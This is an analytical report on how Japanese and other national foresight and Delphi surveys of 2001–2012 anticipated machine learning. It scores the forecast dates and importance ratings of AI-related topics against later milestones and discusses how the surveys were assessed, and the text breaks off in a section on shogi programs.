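# How national foresight and Delphi surveys of 2001–2012 anticipated machine learning

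## What the surveys asked and how to score them

National foresight is a government-run exercise that gathers views on future science and technology to guide research policy. Its best-known tool is the Delphi survey, in which the same experts answer a questionnaire at least twice, seeing the group's earlier answers before each new round. Between about 2000 and 2012, Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea and the European Union, among others, ran foresight exercises in which thousands of experts judged which technologies would arrive, often by when, and how much they would matter. During those years, a fairly small number of researchers were developing the methods behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). The questionnaires survive, along with the forecast years and ratings, so we can check how much of this the experts anticipated.

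### Why governments paid for foresight

Japan was the first country to run these surveys, holding a large one roughly every five years from the start of the 1970s. According to Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, it began them because officials thought the country lacked a strategic vision for science and technology. Japan was catching up with the industrialised countries, and companies did most of the research. A survey of experts could produce a shared view of priorities, which the government could use to guide industry. The oil shock of the 1970s discredited forecasters in most other countries because they had failed to foresee it, but Japan continued its surveys.

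Elsewhere the boom came in the 1990s, when governments wanted a better economic return on the research they paid for, according to Physics World's *Living with foresight*. Havas (2011), in *Governing policy processes and foresight*, adds tight budgets, taxpayers who wanted to know what research money bought, and technology that moved faster than policy. The *Technology Foresight Manual* (2005), a training course from UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, taught foresight to officials in Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet states. Cuhls quotes the usual definition, by the science policy researcher Ben Martin, which describes foresight as a systematic look at the longer-term future, meant to find the research areas and technologies "likely to yield the greatest economic and social benefits".

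Some foresight programmes look for research priorities, and others look for ways to make industry more competitive. Mission-oriented programmes start from social problems, such as ageing or poor health, and look for technologies that could help solve them.

The people who run these programmes insist that foresight differs from forecasting. Havas says a foresight programme has to aim at action, involve several groups of stakeholders, and consider more than one possible future. A Delphi survey that gives a single median year for each topic does not fit this definition well, and Japanese long used one word, *yosoku*, for both activities. Some practitioners use the distinction to argue that nobody should mark the surveys right or wrong.

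### How a Delphi survey works

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to get a group's judgement without the distortions of a meeting, where a persuasive speaker can sway the others and people dislike retreating from a view they have stated aloud. Cuhls notes that Japan's organisers valued the method for a similar reason, since it let experts disagree on paper without confronting each other.

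A survey begins with a list of topics, each a short statement of a future technology or social change. "Nuclear fusion electric power generation furnaces" is the full text of one topic. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government institute, ran Japan's 2005 survey, and its *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005) describes the procedure in detail. More than 170 experts, divided by field into thirteen subcommittees, agreed on 858 topics through discussion.

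The subcommittee members also recommended the respondents. In the autumn of 2004 the organisers sent out 4,219 questionnaires and got 2,659 back. Respondents rated each topic's importance to Japan, and the organisers converted the ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Respondents also ticked the periods in which they expected each topic's technological realization and its social application: 2006–2010, 2011–2015, 2016–2025, 2026–2035, 2036 or later, never, or "do not know". They were to assume that no world war or economic catastrophe would occur.

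That winter the organisers sent the same 2,659 people the questionnaire again, along with the first-round results. People could keep their answers or change them. The organisers wanted opinions to converge, and some people move toward the majority when they see others' answers. The second round brought in 2,239 replies. NISTEP sorted the dates from earliest to latest and published the range of the middle half, which runs from the lower quartile to the upper quartile. The median, or middle date, was the forecast.

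To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the 2005 list had included the invented topic "a system that describes the contents of an everyday photograph in one correct sentence", and a hundred experts had given the following dates for it.

| Period ticked | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 20 | 10 |
| 2011–2015 | 20 | 30 |
| 2016–2025 | 30 | 40 |
| 2026–2035 | 30 | 20 |
| Median | 2019 | 2018 |
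| Middle half of answers | 2012–2027 | 2013–2024 |

We can estimate a median year by assuming that the answers are spread evenly across each period. In the second round, forty of the hundred experts chose a date before 2016, so the fiftieth answer falls a quarter of the way into the group that chose 2016–2025, which gives a median of 2018. This is less exact than it looks, because the median would have been 2016 if ten experts had ticked 2011–2015 instead of 2016–2025. A gap of a year or two between forecast and event therefore means very little, especially for dates in the ten-year bands.

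*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early RAND Delphi study in which the first questionnaire asked the experts on scientific breakthroughs to name the inventions themselves. The organisers then condensed their answers into 49 items. In Japan, by contrast, subcommittees chose the topics and proposed the respondents, so an idea that none of their members took seriously was unlikely to reach the questionnaire.

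### Machine learning, deep learning and the events since 2006

For most software, a programmer writes down the steps and the computer follows them. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper for that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, compares this to a recipe. Machine learning means building software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, an engineer collects labelled photographs of both, runs the program on them, and uses an automatic procedure to adjust the program's internal numbers to reduce its errors. After enough rounds, the program can also sort photographs that were not in the collection.

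A neural network is one kind of program that engineers can train this way. It consists of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers, and it has dominated AI since about 2012.

Neural networks were an old idea by the time of the surveys. John Hopfield described his network in 1982, and Geoffrey Hinton's first learning network, the Boltzmann machine, followed in 1985. Both were tiny. Hopfield's had 30 units and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, and when he tried 100 units, his computer couldn't handle them. Today's large language models can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers. The Academy attributes the change to vast amounts of training data and a huge increase in computing power, and dates the start of the machine learning revolution to around 2010. Many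 researchers had lost interest in neural networks during the 1990s. An expert answering a questionnaire in 2001 or 2004 therefore had good reasons to expect progress from other approaches, such as programs built on hand-written rules and stores of expert knowledge.

These are the events to hold the surveys against:

- **2006:** Hinton and three colleagues develop a way to pretrain a network one layer at a time, which gives the later training a better starting point. Interest in deep networks revives.
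- **2010–2012:** Researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM put deep networks into speech recognisers and cut their error rates sharply.
- **2012:** A deep network from Toronto wins the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The right label is missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the pictures, against 26% for the runner-up.
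- **2016:** AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.
- **2017:** Google researchers publish the transformer, a network design that handles all the words of a passage together. Later language models build on it.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a transformer, and AI becomes a mass consumer product.
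- **Late 2026:** The leading products are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They converse, interpret pictures, write software and prove new mathematical theorems.

Japan's 2001 and 2005 surveys came before everything on this list. Its 2010 survey came after the 2006 revival but before most people outside the field had heard of it.

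### Four questions for scoring a survey

Coverage, the simplest of the four checks, is whether the exercise listed the capability at all. The invented photograph topic passes by design. Checking a real survey requires reading every field, because a capability can appear under an unexpected one. NISTEP, for example, let its subcommittees work independently and did not merge overlapping topics.

Timing error is the forecast year minus the actual year, so a negative number means the forecast was too early. For example, Japan's 1997 survey forecast that livestock would be cloned from a body cell in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered, as Yokoo (2011) recounts in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* The timing error is +18 years.

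The photograph topic, which had a median forecast of 2018, is harder to score. In late 2014, several research groups published networks that wrote captions for photographs, but those captions were often wrong. The public had no chatbot that could describe most snapshots properly until about 2023. The forecast was therefore four years too late (+4) or five years too early (−5), depending on how often a "correct sentence" has to be correct. Where a topic leaves that open, the only fair approach is to give both errors.

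Scoring importance means judging whether the respondents rated a topic as highly as later events justified, which subtraction cannot settle. A rating means little unless it is compared with others in the same survey. Suppose the photograph topic scored 55 on the importance index and the average topic in its field scored 65. Because interpreting pictures is now a standard ability of general-purpose AI, those scores would mean that the experts underrated the topic. An exercise that collected no ratings still gives some evidence, since its organisers had to decide what to put in the summary and the recommendations.

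The mechanism criterion is whether the exercise named learning from data as the way to reach the capability. Suppose the subcommittee in the invented survey had filed the photograph topic under "knowledge bases of everyday objects", expecting specialists to enter facts about chairs and dogs by hand. The survey would fail this criterion, because the networks of 2014 learned from photographs that people had captioned. Although the forecast date was tolerable, a ministry that trusted the topic would have funded the wrong research programme, paying people to write down facts about objects when the scarce resources turned out to be labelled pictures and computing power.

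### The limits of scoring

Vague wording is the biggest problem in scoring the surveys. Japan's 1992 survey included AI "that mimicks the thought process in the brain" as a topic and forecast it for 2017. Official assessors marked it "partially realized" at the end of 2009, and Yokoo lists it among thirteen topics that came true more than five years early. "Partially" could mean that a result counted as realization from some points of view but not from others, so a sceptic could mark the same topic unrealized today without getting any facts wrong. About 70% of the topics in Japan's first five surveys count as realized, including topics marked partially realized. The assessors did not compare forecast years with actual years because the actual years were often too hard to determine.

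RAND's 1964 study included a more precisely worded item, a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. Gordon and Helmer defined "comprehend" as being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams, so the item can be tested. Their panel first dated another item, the widespread use of personality-changing drugs, to 2050. After the organisers sharpened the description, the median fell to 2000, and one round later to 1983. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the clearer wording had helped to narrow the spread of answers, but were less sure what had moved the median. The panel's membership had also changed slightly.

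A topic with a precise threshold can remain unrealized long after the technology becomes useful. If a topic requires speech recognition with "99.9% accuracy", or one wrong word in a thousand, millions of people can use dictation software daily for years before the topic is realized. Human typists would fail to meet that threshold too. A single qualifier can also change the result, as it did for solar cells. The 1971 survey expected solar cell materials with a conversion efficiency above 20% by 1984, and these were developed. In 1987 the experts expected large panels of amorphous silicon, a cheap but inefficient material, to reach the same 20% by 1998, but assessors still marked that topic unrealized in 2009. Scoring a strict topic as a plain miss ignores most of what it got right, so it helps to record both when the capability became useful and when, if ever, it met the topic's exact wording.

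Hindsight can bias the scoring. With 858 topics to choose from, someone can make the survey look ridiculous or prophetic by quoting a few of them accurately. Readers can also mistake any old sentence about computers that adapt for a reference to machine learning. The remedy is to score whole fields, including misses and dead ends, and to read words such as "knowledge" in the sense they had then. NISTEP warned that its topics were not necessarily a systematic or comprehensive account of each field, so a missing topic is better evidence of what the subcommittees thought worth asking about than of what each member privately believed.

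The usual success rate of technology forecasts gives a baseline for scoring the surveys. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and coworkers of forecasts that named a year. About 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. Most of the interesting AI topics are in the longer-range group, so a survey that got a third of them roughly right would have done well.

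The deepest objection to scoring the surveys comes from Cuhls, who has managed foresight projects in Germany since 1992. Cuhls holds that foresight cannot predict and exists to shape the future, and calls the direct evaluation of its "predictions" nonsense. A forecast can change its own outcome. If officials dislike a technology that the experts forecast and cut its funding, the missed date is a sign that the exercise worked. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. After Japan's first survey, ministries used the results to signal to companies in 1972 that they should bet on the fax machine, and it is hard to say whether the experts foresaw the fax or helped to cause it. Gordon and Helmer had already listed self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies among the weaknesses of their method.

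It is fair to ask whether the forecasts were any good, because their dates and ratings informed funding decisions. Much of the evidence for this comes from the foresight community itself. NISTEP stated that its 2005 survey was to provide information for setting priorities in the government's next five-year science plan, because tighter budgets called for "more rational bases". Cuhls reports that the organisers ran the survey earlier than usual so that the results would be ready in time. In Britain, Times Higher Education's *One, two, three* reports that the government directed £30 million to the priorities of its Foresight programme and that industry added £62 million. The Royal Society, the country's academy of sciences, warned that pressure to follow the programme's recommendations could distort the research councils' own programmes.

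The objection is also weaker for AI than for fax machines. Unless a topic specified otherwise, NISTEP asked respondents when it would first be realized anywhere in the world, and the breakthroughs in deep learning came largely from laboratories in Canada, the United States and Britain. The Japanese government's use of the survey results probably didn't change those dates much.

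## Japan's 2001 survey and the official checks made twenty years later

Japan's seventh survey came out in July 2001 and looked ahead to 2030. It had 1,065 topics in sixteen fields, about 200 more topics than the 2005 survey. The Institute for Future Engineering (2012), in *The Seventh Technology Foresight*, a summary of the project, reports that 3,813 of 4,632 questionnaires were returned in the first round and that the second round received 3,106 replies. Information and communications was the second-largest field, with 96 topics and 227 second-round respondents. Electronics, a separate field, had another 69 topics.

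The organisers wanted to start from what people would need as well as from what engineers could offer, so they set up three panels on social needs, covering new social and economic systems, an ageing population with few births, and safety. They also added fields for distribution, management and services. The needs panels didn't help much because the needs they produced diverged and it was unclear which ones mattered, according to Ogasawara in *Science & Technology Forecasting Aimed at Meeting Societal Challenges*. Fourteen technical panels kept control of the questionnaire. They set the topics, chose the respondents and analysed the answers, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Future Technology in Japan Toward the Year 2030* (2012).

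### Five topics with "AI" in them

For *Changes in Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, NISTEP researchers Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the institute's database of old survey topics for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. They found five matching topics in the 2001 survey, half as many as in 1997. Four of the five had already appeared in earlier surveys.

| Topic | Importance in 2001 | Importance in earlier surveys |
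|---|---|---|
| An "AI chip" that can understand emotion | 59 | 64 (1997) |
| A remote-controlled farm robot | 58 | 62 (1992), 61 (1997) |
| A hybrid AI that joins integrated circuits to living cells | 52 | 55 (1987), 57 (1992), 55 (1997) |
| An unmanned vessel for surveying the deep sea | 52 | 51 (1992), 51 (1997) |
| A system that docks ships automatically | 47 | none |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa list importance scores but no forecast years, so timing errors cannot be calculated for these topics. The scores are low. In the first five surveys, even the topics that assessors marked unrealized had an average score of 61.6, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey*. All five AI topics of 2001 scored below that. This comparison across surveys is rough, but three of the four repeated topics also scored lower than in 1997.

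In the classification NISTEP uses to compare surveys, only the emotion chip comes under electronics and information. Two of the others come under transport, one under agriculture and one under health. Most of the things the survey called AI were therefore machines for particular jobs, and people who knew about ships or farms probably rated them.

As Kishimoto and Tomizawa summarise the topics, none of them mentions learning from data. The hybrid of circuits and cells comes closest to naming a mechanism, but it is the wrong one. The AI that advanced rapidly after 2012 runs on ordinary silicon and gets its abilities from training. The emotion chip has a similar problem. Engineers train software on labelled recordings to sort faces or voices by apparent emotion, which may not amount to understanding it, and that software can run on a general-purpose chip.

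Kishimoto and Tomizawa treat these topics as late products of an earlier AI boom that began around 1980. Panels draft their topics some years before a survey comes out, and later panels reuse many of them. On that reading, the 2001 list reflects the hopes of the 1980s more than what computer scientists were doing in 2000.

A keyword search will also miss topics that describe an AI function in other words. One example, from the life-science items in NISTEP's excerpts from *The Seventh Technology Foresight* (2001), is a method for inferring the functions of new proteins from DNA sequences. It scored 93 out of 100, the same as an effective way to stop cancer from spreading, and respondents expected it in 2009.

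That date is hard to grade. Biologists in 2001 could already guess what many proteins did by comparing their sequences with those of known proteins. If that is enough to satisfy the topic, the forecast was at least eight years too late (+8). If the topic requires something closer to AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind network that predicted protein shapes with high accuracy in 2020, the forecast was eleven years too early (−11). Even then, knowing a protein's shape is not enough to establish what it does.

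The 34-point gap between this topic and the emotion chip is partly a difference between fields, since life scientists gave very high scores to many of their own topics. Still, it suggests that the low score for "AI" in 2001 did not extend to everything AI would later be used for. Respondents could rate inference from data as highly as a cancer treatment when its purpose was stated in the topic.

### The preference for known principles

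NISTEP criticised the 2001 list in its report on the next survey. The panel had mostly chosen information technology topics whose principles people already understood, which made the whole field seem to be nearing saturation.

A panel might understandably choose topics with known principles, because experts can date them more accurately and they are easier to defend in a committee. An engineer can estimate how long it will take to make a known kind of memory chip ten times denser, but not how long it will take to make a machine that holds a conversation if nobody knows how to build one. But a list made only of topics with known principles consists of improvements to existing technology, most of them expected fairly soon and few much later. Readers could mistake this pattern for a finding about information technology when it came from the choice of questions.

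The life-science and medical panels were bolder than the information technology panel. One medical topic in the same survey was that researchers would explain how cells become cancerous, a principle the experts didn't yet know. Respondents expected this in 2014 and scored the topic at 89. The survey's format therefore allowed questions about unknown principles, so the information technology panel was cautious by choice.

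A bolder panel might not have listed machine learning either. Taken literally, the preference for known principles didn't exclude it, since Hinton's first learning network was sixteen years old by 2001. The experts lacked evidence that such networks would work well once they were large and had enough data. A panel that wanted unknown principles might just as easily have asked for a theory of consciousness. The preference more plausibly explains why the survey left out open-ended capabilities, such as conversation on any subject, for which there was no accepted approach.

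### How NISTEP marks its old surveys

NISTEP started checking old forecasts during the fifth survey, when the first was about twenty years old, and each later round of checks covered one more survey. For the 2010 round, the twelve panels working on the ninth survey divided the topics of the first five surveys among themselves. According to Yokoo, the panels discussed the topics and judged each one fully realized, partially realized or not realized. They also gave a reason for each failure.

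The usual figure of about 70% combines the first two verdicts. The Institute for Future Engineering's study of realization rates separates them, using the verdicts assessors reached roughly twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
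| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Full realizations fell from 28% to 10%, but partial ones kept the combined total around 70%, which mostly hides the decline. If partial realizations count as half, the drop is noticeable, from about 53% for the second survey to 39% for the fifth.

The share of topics fully realized halved between the second survey and the fifth. The Institute for Future Engineering's explanation is that later surveys asked more often when a technology would be in widespread use. Widespread use depends on social conditions as well as engineering, and assessors often choose "partially realized" because they find it hard to say when something has spread far enough. But this can't explain most of the decline, because topics about widespread use rose only from 25% of the second survey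 to 27% of the fifth.

The forecasts also became longer-term. The institute classed 24% of the first survey's topics as short-term, but less than 2% of the fifth's. Yokoo found that topics with early forecast dates came true more often, so a survey with hardly any of them can be expected to have fewer fully realized topics after twenty years. In Yokoo's figures, the share of fully realized topics rises as a survey gets older, but about 30% of topics remain unrealized however old the survey is.

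Realization rates differ considerably by field. If partly realized topics are counted, the rates are high in environment, safety, health care and life science, and low in transport and energy. Information and communications does well on the stricter measure, which counts only fully realized topics. Topics with low importance scores generally came true less often, but some in information and communications came true anyway. A ministry that ignored a computing topic because of its low score therefore took more of a risk than it would have in other fields, which matters when interpreting the low scores for AI in 2001.

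Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall and accounted for more than 75% of the unrealized medical topics. Cost was also a factor in energy, construction, transport and space. In communications, the assessors attributed around 30% of the unrealized topics in the fourth and fifth surveys to the arrival of another technology. For example, experts in the fifth survey expected that by 2004 an international network using ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, would reach almost every country. The internet provided the worldwide connections instead. The experts had correctly foreseen the demand but tied it to the wrong technology, which this report calls a mechanism error.

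Yokoo (2010), in the article's Japanese original, reports that between 20% and 30% of the topics forecast for after the assessment date had already come true, at least in part. Life science was the extreme case. The assessors counted 29 of the 46 life-science topics that the fifth survey had forecast for 2010 or later as at least partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, which also had many distant forecasts, only one or two topics came true early.

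Yokoo concludes that Delphi surveys predict breakthroughs poorly because the median hides the minority of experts who expect them. The cloning forecasts support this, although the 1971 survey's date was close. It forecast the cloning of laboratory animals for 2000, only about three years after Dolly and far closer than the 1997 survey's forecast. Yokoo reads the 1971 date as a sign that about half the experts thought cloning possible in the long run, not that they knew when it would happen.

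### The second check, of surveys five to seven

In the early 2020s, NISTEP commissioned the Institute for Future Engineering to check the 2001 survey. NISTEP published its evaluation in August 2023 as Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of Long-Term Perspectives on S&T* (2023). The institute's *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2022) sets out the method. The check covered 1,596 topics: all 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that had appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the 2010 assessors had marked unrealized.

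This check relied more on documents. The institute first searched press releases and news reports for evidence. If these didn't settle a topic, it asked NISTEP's network of experts in an online questionnaire. People with experience of earlier foresight surveys then confirmed or changed the verdicts in meetings and interviews. The assessors could also answer "unknown", which the 2010 scheme had not allowed.

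About 70% of the topics again counted as fully or partially realized, but this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one because the two checks covered different mixtures of topics. The second check reassessed 147 topics that had earlier been judged unrealized, and it counted each topic that appeared in both the sixth and seventh surveys only once. The 70% also covers all the topics together, so it doesn't give a separate rate for the 2001 survey or for the five AI topics.

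### What a partial verdict can hide

Under the 2022 scheme, a topic can count as "partially realized" in several situations. Only some of its parts may have come true, its definition may be unclear although something like it exists, or the technology may work in some places or cases but not in others.

One topic in the fifth survey was the rapid development of large-scale software without errors, made possible by better verification. Respondents expected this by 2009, and the assessors that year marked it unrealized for technical reasons. An assessor today could fairly mark it "partially realized", because general-purpose AI can write a large program quickly, though the program will usually contain mistakes. That verdict would give credit for speed, but the harder part of the forecast was the absence of errors, which verification was supposed to deliver.

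The emotion chip topic is worse because, like the 1992 topic on AI that mimics thought, it is so vague that an assessor could defend any of the three verdicts. If enough topics are like this, the realization rate depends heavily on how generous the assessors are. In both checks, the assessors included people who had worked on foresight surveys. That doesn't make them dishonest, but they had no strong reason to be harsh. In the fifth survey, partial verdicts outnumbered full ones by nearly six to one.

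A partial verdict also doesn't record when the progress happened. A technology that half-worked in 2003 and still half-works now gets the same mark as one that made all its progress last year. An AI capability can go from the laboratory to a product used by millions within a few years, so a verdict without dates omits most of what a policymaker would want to know.

### Technologies missing from the list

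The realization rate is the share of listed topics that came true. Coverage is the share of important developments that the panel listed, out of all those that actually happened. If a panel lists 100 topics and 70 come true, its realization rate is 70%, even if it missed the most important development in its field. If it had left out ten of its most speculative topics, all of which failed to come true, the rate would have been 78%, although the panel would have foreseen nothing more.

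The preference for known principles also favours topics that are likely to come true and leaves out those that would have changed the overall forecast. This kind of caution may partly explain the high rate of full realization for information and communications in the first five surveys, though we can't tell how much from the published rates.

Yokoo reasonably defends the 70% figure. Panels sometimes list rival technologies that cannot all succeed, and they deliberately include some ambitious topics. If everything in a survey came true, its topics would have been too cautious to be useful. Yokoo takes the figure as evidence that the surveys are fairly reliable, but warns that they may have omitted important technologies.

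Checking a survey for omissions means looking for descriptions of what a technology does as well as for its name. None of the early surveys used the word "internet", but the 1971 survey listed direct access to foreign databanks, forecast for 1987, and a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels, forecast for 1980. Those experts described what people would do with the internet and left open how it would work. Searching the 2001 survey only for "machine learning" or "neural network" could likewise understate what its panels anticipated.

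The seventh survey collected some ideas from outside its own list. Its first-round questionnaire, sent out in August 2000, invited respondents to describe revolutionary technologies they expected or wanted in the twenty-first century, in any field. About 1,200 did so. *Science and Technology in the 21st Century* (Utsunomiya, Ogasawara and Kuwahara, 2000), a separate report from that December, drew on their comments. It left out time machines and antigravity, but also anything that seemed likely to arrive relatively early in the century. A correct prediction that neural networks would be running speech recognisers within twelve years would therefore have been excluded as too near-term.

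## Japan's 2005 survey: the AI topics scored one by one

The information panel for Japan's eighth survey, published in May 2005, was bolder than the 2001 panel. NISTEP had criticised the earlier list of topics for keeping to known principles, and the new list included machines that write stories, do half of a lawyer's work and think of useful ideas. Respondents gave a year for each of these, so we can compare their expectations for open-ended AI with what happened.

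### Two dates for every topic

NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey Delphi Analysis* (2005) covers 858 topics in thirteen fields and draws on about 2,300 respondents. The fields are divided into 130 smaller areas, such as "information security" and "robot electronics". Information and communications had 75 topics in nine areas. In that field's second round there were 144 respondents, of whom 47% worked for companies and 40% at universities.

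In earlier surveys, topics usually named one stage of development, and respondents estimated when it would be reached. The 2001 list, for example, had a topic on the "practical application" of measures to prevent cancer from spreading. For 2005 the organisers removed the stage from the wording and asked for two dates, one for technological realization and one for social application. For a few topics, such as the spread of electronic money, they asked only for the second date because the technology already existed.

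NISTEP published two slightly different descriptions of technological realization in the same month. *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005) describes it as the time when the technical conditions are in place, for example because practical use is in prospect. In the full Japanese report, the definition that accompanies the questions gives a stricter example, that the technology performs as intended. A promising laboratory demonstration could meet the first description but not the second, which is one reason to score each topic on both a lenient and a strict reading.

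The dates also bunch together. Of the 68 information topics with a date for technological realization, 41 fall between 2011 and 2015, and twelve share the year 2014. Those twelve include 3D television without glasses, a way to measure how comfortable clothes are, and software that builds other software. Many respondents probably ticked 2011–2015 for anything that seemed difficult but not outlandish, rather than having separate reasons to expect each of these in the same year. NISTEP also dropped the decimals, so a median of 2014.9 became 2014.

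### Which topics to score

A topic is scored here if it belongs to the information and communications field and leading products now perform its main function with software trained on data. Twenty-three of the 75 topics qualify. Choosing only the most striking topics instead would have decided the result in advance. The rule excludes topics in which trained software is only part of the solution, such as disaster forecasts from large simulations, and topics that depend as much on new hardware, such as reading information out of the brain. Another reader might add or remove three or four debatable topics.

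Eleven of the 23 topics have a public event that can serve as the actual date. Most of the other twelve concern functions that improved gradually, such as spam filtering, face recognition and fuzzy search. Leaving them out probably makes the survey's forecasts look less accurate than they were, because many of these functions were in everyday use during the 2010s, roughly when respondents expected them.

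The lenient reading in the table counts the first prominent system that did a recognisable version of the task, while the strict reading counts only a system that did everything in the topic's wording. Both timing errors, in brackets, are measured from the forecast date of technological realization.

| Topic | Forecast: realization / application | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
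| Answering questions from the web and summarising what matters | 2010 / 2014 | 2012: Google's search engine shows summaries of facts (−2) | 2021: OpenAI's WebGPT searches the web and writes answers with references (−11) | 50 |
| An electronic secretary with voice recognition, in widespread use | 2011 / 2016 | 2011: Apple releases Siri (0) | 2014: Apple, Google and Microsoft all have voice assistants on phones (−3) | 47 |
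| Reading any text aloud as well as a human voice | 2013 / 2019 | 2017: Google's Tacotron 2 scores almost as high as recordings of a person (−4) | 2022: listeners show no significant preference for recordings over Microsoft's NaturalSpeech (−9) | 48 |
| Recognising diverse objects with 99.9% accuracy | 2014 / 2021 | 2015: a Microsoft network makes fewer errors than a trained person on ImageNet (−1) | No accepted demonstration by late 2026 (−12 or worse) | 51 |
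| Building an application from available components | 2014 / 2021 | 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 writes small working websites and games (−9) | 2025: coding agents build and test whole applications (−11) | 57 |
| Composing a story from fragmented facts, with pictures on request | 2014 / 2021 | 2009: Northwestern University's StatsMonkey writes baseball reports (+5) | 2023: Microsoft's Copilot turns notes into illustrated presentations (−9) | 34 |
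| Presenting music and pictures to suit a description | 2015 / 2025 | 2021: OpenAI's DALL·E makes pictures from a description (−6) | 2023: Google's MusicLM makes music from one (−8) | 30 |
| Beating a professional shogi champion | 2017 / 2024 | 2013: programs beat active professionals (+4) | 2017: a program beats a reigning champion (0) | 26 |
| A telephone that translates in real time, in widespread use | 2017 / 2025 | 2012: the Japanese operator NTT Docomo starts translating calls (+5) | 2024: Samsung builds call translation into its leading phones (−7) | 63 |
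| Doing about half the work of judges, lawyers and patent agents | 2018 / 2028 | 2023: GPT-4 passes the American bar exam (−5) | No accepted demonstration by late 2026 (−8 or worse) | 42 |
| Machine-created ideas that prove useful in many fields, with models of human creativity | 2025 / none | 2025: Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, chip designs and data-centre scheduling (0) | No accepted model of human creativity by late 2026 (−1 or worse) | 42 |

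### Were the dates too early?

The median timing error is −1 year on the lenient reading and about −8 years on the strict one. The respondents did well on the lenient reading, given that few long-range technology forecasts succeed, but were far too optimistic on the strict one. Neither reading supports the idea that experts in 2004 expected these abilities much too late.

Most of the disagreement between the two columns comes from the wording. The forecast for the story topic ranges from five years too late to nine years too early, depending on how the topic is read. StatsMonkey turned the statistics of a baseball game into a readable report, which is a story made from facts, but it relied on templates and rules that people had written and could only write about baseball. If the topic requires a system that can arrange any collection of facts into an explanation and add suitable pictures,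 no system achieved it until the language models of the 2020s.

The object topic has the opposite problem, because its threshold is so precise. By 2015 the best network in the ImageNet contest had an error rate of 3.6%, compared with about 5% for a researcher who had practised on the same task. Respondents would have had good reason to call that a success, only a year later than they had forecast. But researchers later found that about 6% of the labels on ImageNet's evaluation pictures were wrong, so nobody could demonstrate 99.9% accuracy with them, however good the program.

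"Half the work" of a judge or lawyer is even harder to test. Passing the bar exam shows knowledge of the law and some skill in applying it, but lawyers also interview clients, negotiate and take responsibility for advice. AI can now do much of the research and drafting, but whether that is half the work depends on whether we count hours, tasks or fees. Judges also have duties that the law reserves for people. The forecast year for social application, 2028, hasn't arrived yet.

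Respondents expected object recognition, automatic software construction and story writing in 2014, three years before a program would beat a shogi champion. On the strict reading, the shogi win actually came before all three. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of positions and find out how well it did. Nobody can write down equally clear rules for a good story or a useful application. Respondents seem to have judged difficulty partly by how hard each task is for people, and most people find it far harder to beat a shogi champion than to recognise a car.

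Some technologies reached social application much faster than the survey forecast. The average forecast gap between the two dates in this field was 7.1 years, and for the topics in the table it ranged from four to ten. Google used deep networks to search users' photographs in 2013, a year after the Toronto team won the ImageNet contest. It added neural speech synthesis to its voice assistant in 2017, a year after DeepMind published the method. OpenAI opened its picture generator to the public in 2022, less than two years after it announced the first version. A company can send a trained model to millions of existing phones and computers without building a factory or waiting for a clinical trial.

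As a result, two mistakes sometimes cancelled out. Respondents forecast a natural voice too early but allowed too long for it to reach products, so their application date of 2019 was only two years late (+2). For pictures from descriptions, the realization forecast was six to eight years early, but the application forecast of 2025 was three years late (+3). Translating telephones don't fit this pattern, because twelve years passed between Docomo's service and Samsung's phones. The application forecast of 2025 was still only one year late (+1).

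The electronics field provides a rough check on how firmly experts held these dates. NISTEP's electronics questionnaire included a wearable translator with voice input and output, which respondents expected in 2013, four years before the information respondents expected the interpreting telephone. The wording explains some of the difference, since the telephone had to be in widespread use, but the two devices need much the same software. A forecast could evidently shift by a few years depending on which experts answered and how the panel described the product.

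Electronics respondents also dated a system that drives a car to a chosen destination, expecting realization in 2016 and application in 2026. Google gave a blind man a ride in a car with nobody else on board in 2015, and its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. On that evidence, the realization date was one year too late (+1) and the application date six years too late (+6). Someone who requires the car to reach any destination in any weather would call both forecasts too early. Respondents outside the information field could therefore also give a plausible date for an ability that now depends on machine learning.

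### The shogi forecast

In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, a player who captures a piece can later put it back on the board as their own, so the number of possible moves stays large until the end of the game. This makes shogi harder than chess for a program that works by looking ahead. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but at the time of the survey no program could beat a top shogi professional.

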